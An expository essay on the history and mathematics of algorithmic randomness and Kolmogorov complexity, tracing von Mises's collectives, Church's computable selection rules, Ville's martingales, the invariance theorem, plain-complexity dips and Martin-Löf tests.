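# Definitions of algorithmic randomness and Kolmogorov complexity: where they agree, and what depends on the choice of machine

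## Sequences, algorithms and what a definition must achieve

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what makes a single sequence of 0s and 1s random. Kolmogorov complexity, which developed alongside it in the 1960s, measures how complicated a finite object is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. By the mid-1970s mathematicians had proved that three definitions of a random infinite sequence are equivalent: it passes every effective statistical test, no program compresses it, and no effective betting strategy wins on it. The complexity of a finite object, however, still depends on the computer that runs the programs.

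Twenty coin tosses are enough to show the difficulty behind both subjects. A fair coin can produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences of twenty tosses, each with the same probability, a little under one in a million. Twenty heads in a row is one of these sequences, and HTTHTHHHTTHTHHTTTHTH is another. Only the first would make anyone want to inspect the coin, yet both have the same probability. As Terwijn (2015) points out in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, probability is a theory about sets of outcomes and doesn't explain what makes an individual outcome random. Intuition doesn't help much either. Terwijn tossed a coin fifty times to get a real example, and the result began with four heads, which he concedes some readers will find suspicious. People who invent "random" sequences tend to avoid runs like that.

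Laplace gave a partial answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* quotes. He wrote that we sort outcomes into classes, and that a hundred heads in a row seems extraordinary because few runs follow an easily grasped rule and enormously many are irregular. Of the possible runs of twenty tosses, 184,756 contain exactly ten heads, as the mixed run above does, and only one contains twenty. But the mixed run also belongs to a class of one, the class of runs identical to HTTHTHHHTTHTHHTTTHTH. Laplace needs a reason to count "all heads" as a rule but not membership in that class, and he does not define "easy to grasp" mathematically.

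Facts about the coin do not provide the reason. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes a random process from a random product. Tossing a fair coin is a random process, but it can have an orderly product, such as twenty heads in a row. Scientists often have only the product. They start with the data, and whether the data seem patternless helps them decide whether to look for a deterministic or a statistical theory. They therefore need a test of the data that does not require knowing the process.

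Sequences that are partly orderly and partly random make randomness harder to define. Downey and Hirschfeldt (2024) describe tossing a coin for each bit of an orderly sequence and, if it lands heads, replacing that bit with the corresponding bit of a random sequence. If the orderly sequence is all 0s, about a quarter of the bits in the result are 1s. The result is clearly biased but still very hard to predict in detail. A good definition should also be informative about sequences like this.

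### Infinite sequences and fair-coin measure

Most of the definitions concern infinite binary sequences, because finite runs leave no natural place for a sharp line between random and non-random. Twenty heads can be turned into a mixed run with ten tails by changing one toss at a time, and none of the ten changes plausibly turns an orderly run into a random one. Changing finitely many bits of an infinite sequence should make no difference to whether it is random, so a yes-or-no definition becomes possible. Finite runs still appear in the definitions as prefixes. The prefix of length n is the first n bits of a sequence, so 0101 is the prefix of length four of 010101….

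Probabilities for infinite sequences are also defined through prefixes. Half of all sequences begin with 1, half of those begin with 11, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* builds the measure from this halving, giving measure 2^-n to the set of sequences that begin with a given string of n bits. The sequences that begin with 011, for example, have measure 1/8. The measures of sets that do not overlap add, so the sequences that begin with either 1 or 00 have measure 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This is called the fair-coin measure because the measure of a set is the probability that endless independent tosses of a fair coin produce a sequence in it.

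A set of infinite sequences has measure zero if, for every m, some collection of prefixes covers the whole set and has total measure at most 2^-m. One example is the set of sequences with a 0 in every second place. Among the first 2m bits of such a sequence, m must be 0 and the other m can be anything, which leaves 2^m possible prefixes. Each has measure 2^-2m, so together they have measure 2^-m. There are as many of these sequences as there are infinite sequences altogether, but tossing a fair coin forever has probability zero of producing one.

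Any set with just one member also has measure zero. For any m, the prefix of m zeros covers the sequence 0000… and has measure 2^-m. The first m bits of a sequence of real coin tosses cover that sequence in the same way. The original puzzle therefore remains for infinite sequences, because every individual sequence, orderly or not, has probability zero.

### Why no sequence has every property of probability one

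A more promising idea is to define a random sequence as one that has every property of probability one. A property has probability one if the sequences that lack it form a set of measure zero. In 1909 Émile Borel proved that one such property is having 0s and 1s in equal proportion in the long run, a version of the law of large numbers. A random sequence ought to have this property and all the others, since a sequence that lacks one is atypical in a way that coin tosses almost never are.

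No sequence satisfies this definition. For any sequence X, even one produced by tossing a fair coin, the property of being different from X has probability one, because only X lacks it and a set containing only X has measure zero. X therefore lacks at least one property of probability one, so it does not satisfy the definition.

The definition needs to include some properties of the form "being different from X". A random sequence should be different from 010101…, for example, so a definition that excluded all such properties would have to rule out 010101… some other way.

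One could instead define randomness by collecting desirable properties one at a time. The sequence 101010… has equal proportions of 0s and 1s, so the law of large numbers does not exclude it. Borel normality does exclude it, because it requires all blocks of the same length to appear equally often in the long run, and the block 11 never appears. David Champernowne's sequence, 011011100101110111…, is formed by writing the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another. It is Borel normal, but a short program can predict every bit from its position. Another property could be added to exclude Champernowne's sequence, but someone would then find another exception. *Chance versus Randomness* rates the prospects of this approach as dim, which seems fair.

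By the end of the 1930s, the problem of defining a random sequence looked unsolvable to some of the people closest to it. *A New Start*, a chapter of Michiel van Lambalgen's 1987 thesis on random sequences, recounts how Jean Ville ended his 1939 book in resignation. Ville thought a random sequence should obey all the laws of probability, but no sequence can, and any selection among the laws appeared arbitrary. Richard von Mises had earlier met the same obstacle with rules for choosing which tosses to bet on.

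The idea works if we restrict it to countably many properties. A collection is countable if its members can be arranged in a list as first, second, third and so on. Suppose each property on such a list has probability one. For any m, we can cover the exceptions to the first property with prefixes of total measure at most 2^-(m+1), the exceptions to the second with prefixes of total measure at most 2^-(m+2), and so on. Together, the covers have measure at most 2^-m. The exceptions to the entire list therefore form a set of measure zero, so almost every sequence has every property on the list. The contradiction arose only because there are uncountably many sequences X, each with its own property of being different from X.

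Algorithms provide a countable list of properties that does not look arbitrary. An algorithm is a finite text in a finite alphabet, and one can list all such texts, shortest first. We therefore keep only the properties whose exceptions an algorithm, given m, can cover with prefixes of total measure at most 2^-m. Being different from 010101… stays on the list because a program can easily produce the prefixes of that sequence, but for almost every X, being different from X drops out because no algorithm produces suitable covers. Martin-Löf took this approach in *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966). Mathematicians who prove a law of probability usually construct such covers anyway, so the restriction keeps most of the familiar laws. Van Lambalgen mentions the ergodic theorem, a far-reaching generalization of the law of large numbers, as a possible exception.

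The restriction also answers an old objection from the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal, who held that any formal definition of disorder must end in contradiction, since whatever one can define exactly is no longer disorderly. Terwijn replies that this applies only to an absolute notion of randomness. A sequence is random relative to a class of tests or descriptions, and a different class gives a different notion. (Equating "random" with "undefinable" does not work. By a result of Kurt Gödel, the axioms of set theory are consistent with every set being definable, in which case nothing would be random.) Making randomness relative is a concession, because one must then say which class of algorithms to use and why.

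### What algorithms can compute, list and approximate

A function is computable if some finite step-by-step procedure produces its value for every input. For example, the function that gives the nth bit of Champernowne's sequence is computable, because a procedure can write out the binary numbers in order until n bits have appeared and read off the last. "Procedure" has many formal definitions, including Alan Turing's machines, and they all yield the same computable functions.

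Some programs run forever on some inputs. Turing's halting problem is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input, and no algorithm can solve it in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then one could use H to write a program D that takes the text of a program as input, halts if that program would run forever when given its own text, and runs forever if it would halt. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

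Listing the members of a set is easier than deciding whether a given item belongs to it. *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2019) describes the standard method for listing the programs that halt, called dovetailing. An algorithm runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down every program that halts. Every halting program eventually appears on the list. A set that an algorithm can list in this way is computably enumerable. We can't conclude that a program never halts because it hasn't appeared yet, since it might halt later. If an algorithm can list both a set and everything outside it, the set is computable, because we can run both lists and wait for the item to appear on one of them. An algorithm can also list all programs, but no algorithm can list exactly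 those that halt on every input, and this asymmetry matters a great deal for definitions of randomness.

The same one-sidedness occurs with numbers. A real number is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce increasing fractions that converge to it from below, even if the algorithm gives no bound on the remaining distance. (Franklin and Porter use the term "left-c.e.") For example, number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, start from zero, and add 2^-n whenever program n halts. The total approaches a limit no greater than 1. Anyone who could tell how close the total was to its limit could solve the halting problem. Once the remaining distance is less than 2^-n, program n can no longer halt if it hasn't already, because halting would add 2^-n and push the total past the limit. By contrast, the usual methods for computing π come with a bound on the error.

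A function is lower semicomputable if a single algorithm approximates all its values from below in this way. Such quantities arise when algorithms produce covers. As an algorithm lists prefixes, the measure of the set they cover never decreases, but an observer may never know how much more it will grow.

The last tool is the universal machine, a single machine that can imitate all the others. Here a machine is anything that computably turns some binary strings into binary strings. List all machines as M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on, and define U by the rule

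U(1^e 0 σ) = M_e(σ),

where 1^e stands for e ones in a row and σ for any binary string. To make U behave like M_3 on the input 01, feed it 111001: three ones to select the machine, a 0 to mark the end of the selection, then the input. Imitating M_3 costs four extra bits, however long the input is. The price is fixed, but it depends on M_3's place in the list, and someone with a different list pays a different price. A machine that stands in place 1,000 costs 1,001 bits.

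The 1,001 bits hardly matter for a string of a billion bits, but they matter enormously for twenty tosses. We can even build a universal machine that prints HTTHTHHHTTHTHHTTTHTH, coded in bits, when its whole program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine imitates U on the remaining bits. On this machine, no sequence of twenty tosses is simpler than HTTHTHHHTTHTHHTTTHTH.

### Carnap's criteria and two questions

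One way to judge a definition of randomness is by the four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 for explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one. First, the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it for the purpose at hand. The similarity need not be perfect, and Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) retells Carnap's example of biologists replacing the everyday concept of a fish with one that leaves out whales. Second, the new concept should be more exact, with explicit rules for its use. Third, it should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it figures in many general statements; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* adds that for a logical concept these are theorems. Fourth, it should be simple, though simplicity ranks below the rest and serves mainly to choose between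 candidates that do well on the other three. All four are matters of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that on this view no explication is the correct one and several can exist side by side. Defining a random sequence as one that has every property of probability one is exact and simple, but it fails on similarity, because it makes every sequence non-random, and on fruitfulness, because there is little to prove about an empty set.

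People who want to define agency exactly face a similar task, since the word is familiar, some cases are clear, and there are several ways to make it precise. Randomness interests them because definitions that started from different intuitions turned out to agree, and because some proposed definitions of agency measure simplicity by program length. They therefore have reason to ask what agreement between separate definitions shows about whether those definitions are right, and what is lost where the answer still depends on the choice of a universal machine.

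## The first definitions and why they failed, 1919–1940

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed to rebuild probability theory on random sequences, which he called collectives. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), he thought probability theory should study collectives as geometry studies lines and planes, and he took collectives to be infinite just as geometers take lines to be infinite. In his theory a probability was only a frequency within a collective, so he could not use probabilities to define a collective.

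Von Mises laid down two axioms for coin tosses written as 0s and 1s. First, the proportion of 1s among the first N bits must approach a limit p as N grows. Second, the proportion of 1s must approach the same p in every infinite subsequence that an admissible selection rule picks out. A selection rule determines whether to select each bit, and may use the bit's position and all earlier bits, but not the bit itself or later ones.

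Take the rule "bet after three zeros", which might appeal to a gambler who thinks a 1 is then due. From

10001100001010001101

it selects the fifth, tenth, eleventh and seventeenth bits, which are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Four bits prove nothing, but in a collective with p = 1/2 only half of all the selected bits are 1s in the long run. Now consider the sequence that repeats 00010111 forever. Half its bits are 1s, but a 1 follows every run of three zeros, so the rule selects 1111… and the sequence is not a collective. The same rule is useless against 010101…, which never has three zeros in a row. To exclude that sequence we need another rule, such as "select every second bit".

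Von Mises called his second axiom the principle of the excluded gambling system, and his evidence for it was the long record of failed systems at casinos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proofs of Selected Theorems* shows by induction that the axiom makes every collective with p = 1/2 Borel normal. Suppose every block of n bits appears with frequency 2^-n. The rule "select the bit after this block" must give a subsequence that is half 1s, so each way of extending the block by one bit appears with frequency 2^-(n+1). Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested, in effect, allowing only rules of this kind. But then Champernowne's sequence would be a collective, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random.

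Von Mises gave examples of admissible rules but did not define admissibility, and if all rules are allowed, there are no collectives with p strictly between 0 and 1. Let X be any sequence with infinitely many 1s, and let n_1, n_2, n_3, … be the positions of those 1s. The rule "select the bits in positions n_1, n_2, n_3, …" depends only on positions and reads no bits, yet it selects 1111… from X. Every candidate with such a p has infinitely many 1s, so a rule of this kind excludes it.

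Erich Kamke published this objection in 1933. Von Mises answered that the list of positions uses the outcomes of X and so is not admissible. *Roots of Randomness*, another chapter of van Lambalgen's thesis, defends von Mises on the grounds that Kamke assumed all sets of positions exist in advance, whereas for von Mises a function had to be constructed. This defense represents von Mises's view fairly, but it still leaves "admissible" undefined.

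### Wald's lists and Church's computable rules

Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, proposed a repair in 1935 after hearing Popper lecture on collectives. He allowed only a countable list of rules, because a formal language has only countably many formulas and so can express only countably many rules.

Collectives then exist, and Bienvenu and Shen (2018) give a short modern argument in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*. Suppose a rule selects from endless tosses of a fair coin. Since it decides before each toss, the selected tosses are also fair, and by the law of large numbers there is probability zero that it selects infinitely many with a limiting frequency other than 1/2. The exceptions to each rule therefore have measure zero, and because the list of rules is countable, almost every sequence is a collective with respect to it. This satisfied von Mises, who argued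 in a 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, that any particular calculation needs only countably many rules, so one can always assume a collective with respect to them.

Alonzo Church was less satisfied, because the rules one can express depend on the formal language. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940) he proposed admitting only the computable rules. He pointed out that a roulette player cannot use a system corresponding to a function that is known to exist but that nobody can calculate. There are only countably many computable rules, so Wald's theorem applies to them. Choosing them is also much less arbitrary than choosing a language, because the formal definitions of computability are all equivalent.

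Church's definition excludes every sequence that a program can generate, including Champernowne's, because the program can also work out where the 1s are and select them. So nobody can compute an example to prove that these collectives exist. Church conceded that this made elementary questions about coins depend on non-constructive mathematics, but noted that any stricter definition would have the same drawback.

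### Ville's one-sided sequence

Church's definition is exact and captures a sensible idea about gambling, but Jean Ville, a French student who had attended the same Vienna seminar as Wald, had already shown that no definition of this kind can work. In his 1955 *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, he recalled asking whether some sets of measure zero escape all the selection rules on a list. He proved in his 1939 book that some do. For any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence that satisfies both of von Mises's axioms with p = 1/2 but in which no prefix has more 0s than 1s, so the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 without ever dropping below it.

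The construction is easiest to follow with one rule, "select the bit after a 1". We build the sequence bit by bit, so we know whether the rule will select each bit before we write it. We alternate 1s and 0s among the selected bits, starting with 1, and do the same separately among the rest. This produces 11001100….

Now we add a second rule, "select every bit in an even position". Each new bit belongs to one of four classes, depending on which of the two rules select it, and we alternate 1s and 0s within each class, starting with 1. The result repeats 11100100. Each rule selects all the bits in two of the classes, and each class is half 1s, so the selected subsequence is also half 1s. At every point in the sequence, each class has had at least as many 1s as 0s, so the whole sequence has too.

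With n rules there are 2^n classes, and the same argument works. For an infinite list, we introduce the rules one at a time, far enough apart that the unpaired 1s do not affect the limits. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald had used essentially this construction to prove that collectives exist. His proof therefore already produced one-sided sequences, though he did not remark on it.

Sequences like these break the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the count of 1s strays from n/2 in n fair tosses. For any α below 1, with probability one, the count exceeds n/2 by more than α√(½ n ln ln n) for infinitely many n and falls below n/2 by more than that for infinitely many other n. For any α above 1, with probability one, each happens only finitely often. At a million tosses the square root is about 1,146. In Ville's sequence the count never falls below n/2.

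The definition, though exact and plausible, therefore admitted sequences that nobody would call random. Wald's theorem had shown that it was not too strict, but not that it was strict enough. Nor was it evidence of strictness that collectives obey the law of large numbers, since von Mises had made that law an axiom. Some collectives violate another law of probability, which his axioms did not include.

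### Ville's martingales

Ville thought the fault lay in the kind of betting that selection rules describe. A gambler who follows a selection rule in effect stakes the same sum on every selected toss. In Bienvenu and Shen's version of this game, the gambler may run up any debt but wins only if the gains grow in proportion to the number of bets. A gambler who never goes into debt, and whose capital grows to infinity more slowly than that, does not win. Ville allowed the stakes to vary and ruled out borrowing.

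Ville had been struck by Laplace's remark that a gambler can profit from knowing a coin is biased without knowing which way. Suppose the probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45. Two heads in a row then have probability 0.2525 instead of 0.25. A gambler who stakes $1 on heads and, after a win, $2 on heads again gains one cent on average. Knowing that a sequence is one-sided is similarly vague, and Ville wanted a kind of betting that could exploit it.

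He described a strategy by the capital it yields. A martingale is a function d that assigns to each finite string σ the gambler's capital, never negative, after the outcomes in σ. The game is fair if

2d(σ) = d(σ0) + d(σ1),

which means that the present capital is the average of the two amounts the gambler may have after the next toss.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stakes 0.50 on the first bit being 1. Then d(1) = 1.50 and d(0) = 0.50. After a 1 the gambler stakes 0.50 on the next bit being 0, so d(10) = 2 and d(11) = 1. After a 0 the gambler bets nothing, so d(00) = d(01) = 0.50. The average of the four possible amounts after two tosses is (2 + 1 + 0.50 + 0.50)/4 = 1, the starting capital. The fairness equation guarantees this average after any number of tosses.

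From this we can prove Ville's inequality: the probability that a martingale ever multiplies its starting capital by k is at most 1/k. Suppose the starting capital is 1 and the gambler stops betting on first reaching k, which does not change the probability of getting there. After N tosses, the average capital over all 2^N strings is still 1. If the gambler has reached k on a fraction q of the strings, those strings contribute at least qk to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. So qk ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/k. This holds for every N, so it holds for the probability of ever reaching k. For example, a gambler who cannot borrow has at most a one in a thousand chance of turning $1 into $1,000 at a fair game.

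A martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital grows beyond every bound, and by Ville's inequality this has probability zero. Ville also proved the converse, that for every set of measure zero some martingale succeeds on all its members. So for any law that holds with probability one, some martingale succeeds on every sequence that violates it, including sequences that selection rules do not rule out.

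Zaffora Blando's *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* (2015) gives an explicit strategy for betting against one-sided sequences, such as those in which the 1s never fall behind the 0s. If the lead of the 1s tends to infinity, the gambler stakes a fixed sum on 1 every time. The capital rises and falls with the lead, so the gambler never goes broke and the capital eventually exceeds any bound. Otherwise, the lead returns infinitely often to some value L and, from some toss onward, never falls below it. After that toss, whenever the lead returns to L, the next bit must be 1, so the gambler can safely stake everything on it. In 11001100…, the lead returns to L = 0 every four tosses.

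The gambler does not know L or N, but can divide the starting capital among countably many strategies, one for each pair of values and one for the case where the lead keeps growing. If the capital in any one strategy grows without bound, so does the gambler's total.

We still have to choose a list of martingales, because every sequence has a martingale that succeeds on it. Ville proposed using those we can state. Claus-Peter Schnorr replaced that loose description with an algorithmic one only around 1970.

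### How von Mises and Wald replied

At a colloquium in Geneva in October 1937, Maurice Fréchet, Ville's thesis supervisor, presented the theorem as part of a broad attack on collectives. Von Mises was absent but replied in the proceedings, "J'accepte ce théorème, mais je n'y vois pas une objection" (I accept this theorem, but I see no objection in it). He also admitted that he did not understand Ville's alternative. William Feller, reviewing Ville's first note, had summarized the result correctly but had seen no reason why anyone should want it.

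Van Lambalgen thinks von Mises was right to be unmoved by Ville's objection. Collectives were a device for deriving frequencies in finite runs of observations, and von Mises's axioms do yield a version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite runs. On this view, an infinite collective need not obey every law that measure theory proves about infinite sequences. Zaffora Blando agrees that Ville refuted only a definition of unpredictability, which she says von Mises was not seeking. Even if this saves his theory of probability, collectives still fail as a definition of randomness. Von Mises had also justified his second axiom by claiming that no gambling system can work, so a system that beats some collectives is at least awkward for him.

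Van Lambalgen has a better point about the theorem itself. The second axiom concerns only infinite subsequences, so a sequence automatically passes any rule that selects finitely many of its bits. The rule "select the next bit whenever the 0s are ahead" selects infinitely many bits from almost every sequence, but none from Ville's. The natural remedy, requiring every rule to select infinitely many bits, is too strong because some rules should select only finitely many bits from a random sequence. For example, "select the next bit if all the bits so far are 1s" selects infinitely many bits only from 1111….

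Wald complained at Geneva that people who had criticized the theory for excluding some sequences were now criticizing it for not excluding enough. But he also offered a repair. He called a rule singular if the set of sequences from which it selects infinitely many bits has measure zero, and he called a collective strong if no singular rule on the list selects infinitely many of its bits. The rule "select the next bit if the 0s have never been ahead" is singular, because in fair tosses the 0s eventually take the lead with probability one. It selects every bit of Ville's sequence, so that sequence is not a strong collective.

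Fréchet admired the idea but objected that it spoiled the simplicity of von Mises's theory, and as far as Bienvenu and colleagues know, nobody took it further. They add that if the singular rules are the computable ones, the definition gives exactly the sequences that are random by Martin-Löf's 1966 definition. Wald had published his half of that definition by 1938, and Church had published his by 1940. But Church's article does not mention Ville, and Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms let probabilists work without defining a random sequence. According to *A New Start*, interest in the problem dwindled until 1963.

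## Program length and statistical tests, 1960–1966

Between 1960 and 1965, three people independently came to measure the complexity of a finite string by program length. Each wanted the measure for a different purpose, and only one had been thinking about collectives.

Ray Solomonoff wanted a method for making predictions. In a 1997 recollection reproduced in *Biography and Pictures*, he described wondering whether scientists could discover all scientific truths by one general method. Suppose the data so far are 010101. A program that repeats 01 forever fits them, and so does a program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. Solomonoff proposed to base the prediction on every program that fits, giving longer programs less weight, so that "repeat 01" counts for more than the longer alternative. He used program length only to set these weights. He circulated the idea in reports in 1960 and 1962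 and was the first of the three to publish it in a journal. But in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) warned that the paper contained few rigorous results and told readers how to modify his main equation if it turned out to be meaningless. Leonid Levin, a student whom Kolmogorov had instructed to read and cite the work, soon gave up. Bienvenu and Shen find a very clear proof of the invariance theorem in it, though readers have to extract the statement of the theorem from the proof.

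Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at program length while trying to define randomness in terms of frequencies. He had long agreed with von Mises that only frequencies could connect probability with real phenomena, but he thought limits of infinite sequences were no help with finite data. As Bienvenu and colleagues recount, in 1963 he proposed calling a long finite sequence random if no simple selection rule changes the frequency of 1s by much. This proposal relied on there being few simple rules, whereas Wald had relied on there being countably many rules. Kolmogorov therefore needed a measure of how simple an algorithm is, and he had one by the autumn of 1964.

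By 1965, Kolmogorov wanted program length mainly as a measure of information, rather than as a way to define randomness. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), the English version of a paper from early that year, he asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. Claude Shannon's information theory measures a message against the probabilities of all the messages that someone might have sent. Kolmogorov wrote that this suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he questioned what probability distribution Tolstoy's novel could have been drawn from. The length of the shortest program that prints the text requires no such distribution. His department in Moscow estimated upper bounds on this length for literary texts by having people guess how a passage continued, and the results ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. Kolmogorov discusses randomness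 only in the paper's last paragraph, where he treats the most complex members of a large, simply described set as its random members.

Gregory Chaitin, then a schoolboy, suggested in a 1962 essay that a string is random if no program shorter than the string produces it. He wrote a book-length paper on the subject in the summer of 1965. In the part published in 1966 he measured the size of Turing machines, and in the part published in 1969 he used Kolmogorov's definition.

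Levin nearly became a fourth discoverer. As a high-school student in Kiev, he tried to measure a number's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that defines it, but he could not show that this measure was independent of the formal language. A teacher asked Kolmogorov about the problem, and Kolmogorov replied that his forthcoming paper answered it.

### Plain complexity and the invariance theorem

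The plain complexity C(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x, where U is the universal machine defined earlier by U(1^e 0 σ) = M_e(σ).

Franklin and Porter compare a string of 50,000 1s with the results of 50,000 coin tosses. A program for the first string needs 16 bits for the number 50,000 and a fixed number of bits for the instruction to print that many 1s. For the tosses, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains all of them. Every string has a program that contains it in full. If M_k is the machine that prints its input unchanged, then C(x) is at most n + k + 1 for every string x of n bits.

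The definition ignores running time. Kolmogorov considered this an important disadvantage, because a string may have a very short program that would take an absurdly long time to finish.

The proof of the invariance theorem takes only a few lines. Let V be any machine. It has some place on the list, so V = M_e for some e. If p is the shortest program that makes V print x, then U prints x when its program is 1^e 0 p. Therefore

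C(x) ≤ C_V(x) + e + 1,

where C_V is complexity measured with V. The constant is simply the length of the prefix 1^e 0 that makes U imitate V, and it is the same for every x. If V is universal too, some fixed prefix makes V imitate U, and the same argument gives an inequality in the other direction. The two complexities of a string then never differ by more than a constant c, however long the string is.

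The details of the prefix affect the size of the constant but not the theorem. Gács, in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, writes the machine's number in binary and adds a marker bit after each digit, so the prefix for machine number 1,000 takes 20 bits instead of 1,001. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses "Kolmogorov's Thesis" for the claim that no formal mechanism can yield an essentially shorter code. The claim resembles Church's about computability, except that "essentially" allows code lengths to differ by a constant.

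### Most strings have no short program

There are 2^j programs of exactly j bits, so the number of programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, and fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n−k bits. So of the 2^n strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits. For example, twenty coin tosses have 1,048,576 possible results, but only 1,023 programs have nine bits or fewer, so fewer than one result in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits.

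This argument holds for any machine, so although different machines compress different strings, the same limit applies to how many they can compress.

Statistical regularities make a string compressible. About 2^876 strings of 1,000 bits contain exactly 700 1s. A program can identify one of them by giving the length, the number of 1s and the string's position in an alphabetical list of all such strings. The position takes about 876 bits, and the two numbers take perhaps 40 more. The program is therefore some 80 bits shorter than the string, less a constant that depends on the machine. An ordinary imbalance saves almost nothing. Gács notes that a string of n bits whose 0s fall short of half by no more than √n, about 32 for 1,000 bits, can still have maximal or nearly maximal complexity.

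Gács also retells a puzzle of Levin's. In thirty consecutive elections the ruling party receives 99.x per cent of the vote, and in every second election the digit x is the corresponding digit of π. If the digits were random, the probability of this would be 10^-15. The government can reply that every sequence of thirty digits is improbable, and that nobody mentioned π before the elections. But only a few patterns have short descriptions, so a gambler could have bet a little on each of them in advance and still have won a fortune on this one. Thirty typical digits take about 100 bits to describe, but these thirty take only about 50 bits plus a program for π.

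This is roughly what Laplace's explanation lacked. A short program can express the rule "all heads", but normally not the rule "identical to HTTHTHHHTTHTHHTTTHTH". But if the shortest program for π takes more than 50 bits on the chosen machine, thirty elections are too few for using π to shorten their description.

Although almost every string is close to incompressible, we can almost never prove it of a particular one. Chaitin told Mind Matters (2021) that this fascinated him. For any axioms that prove no falsehoods and any number L, a program can search through all proofs from the axioms until it finds one showing that some string x has C(x) > L, and then print x. The program contains the axioms and L, so its length is a constant plus about log₂ L bits. For large enough L, the program is shorter than L bits and cannot find such a proof, because it would then print a string that has no program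 that short. The axioms therefore never prove C(x) > L for any string x when L is large enough, even though C(x) > L is true for all but finitely many strings.

C is therefore not computable either, since computing C(x) would prove its value. We can only approximate C(x) from above, by dovetailing all programs and recording the shortest that has printed x so far.

### Complexity dips

Per Martin-Löf went to Moscow in 1964 to study with Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov was interested in finite strings, but Martin-Löf preferred infinite sequences, mainly because he found the arbitrary constants annoying. The obvious way to get rid of them is to call a sequence random if, for some c, every prefix of length n has complexity at least n − c. Changing the universal machine changes c but not which sequences qualify.

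No sequence does. Let X be any sequence, and suppose it begins with 011. Putting a 1 in front preserves the leading 0 and gives 1011, which is eleven in binary. The next eleven bits of X then serve as a program for a machine V, which counts the bits of its program, writes the count in binary, removes the first 1, and prints what remains followed by the program itself. Given those eleven bits, V prints the first fourteen bits of X, because it recovers the first three from the program's length.

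The same trick works for the first m bits of X, whatever they are. With a 1 in front, they represent a number N between 2^m and 2^(m+1) − 1. Given the next N bits of X as its program, V prints the first m + N bits, which saves m bits. U needs a fixed number of extra bits, d, to simulate V. For any c, choosing m greater than c + d therefore gives a prefix whose complexity is less than its length minus c. The savings grow with length. V saves 20 bits on a prefix between about one and two million bits long, and in general the complexity falls about log₂ n below n for infinitely many n.

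These dips occur even when X comes from real coin tosses, so they are not caused by patterns in X. They arise because plain complexity counts the bits of a program but not the information in its length. Gács expresses the same fact as an identity: up to a constant, describing x together with the number C(x) takes no more bits than describing x alone, because C(x) can be found by counting the bits of the shortest program for x. He calls such identities "pathological" in some sense. Levin and Chaitin later removed the dips with prefix-free complexity, in which no valid program may be the beginning of another.

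Martin-Löf told Kolmogorov about the dips on a train to the Caucasus in March 1965. Kolmogorov was so interested that he had Martin-Löf present the results in Tbilisi on the way back. But because of the dips, Martin-Löf still had no definition of an infinite random sequence, and he found one only after returning to Sweden that summer.

### Martin-Löf tests

At that time Martin-Löf did not know the work of Wald, Church or Ville. But he had inherited a book by Borel at sixteen, and from reading Borel he knew the idea that a random sequence should avoid sets of probability zero. He took the form of his definition from statistics. A statistician who suspects a coin chooses a set of outcomes with a small total probability, say 1/16, and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if one of them occurs. Martin-Löf used a series of such sets, with probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

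A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets U_1, U_2, U_3, … that meets two conditions. First, a single algorithm, given m, lists finite prefixes, and U_m is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with a listed prefix. (In the usual terminology, the sets are open and the series is uniformly enumerable.) Second, the fair-coin measure of U_m is at most 2^-m. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every U_m, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

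In one simple test, U_m contains the sequences whose first m bits are all 0, so its measure is 2^-m. A sequence that begins with 001 lies in U_1 and U_2 but not in U_3, so the test rejects it at the level 1/4 but not at 1/8. Only 0000… lies in every U_m and therefore fails the test. If we replace the m zeros with the first m bits of Champernowne's sequence, only Champernowne's sequence fails. We can do this for any sequence that a program can generate, so no computable sequence is random. Martin-Löf's definition therefore has the same drawback as Church's, that nobody can compute an example.

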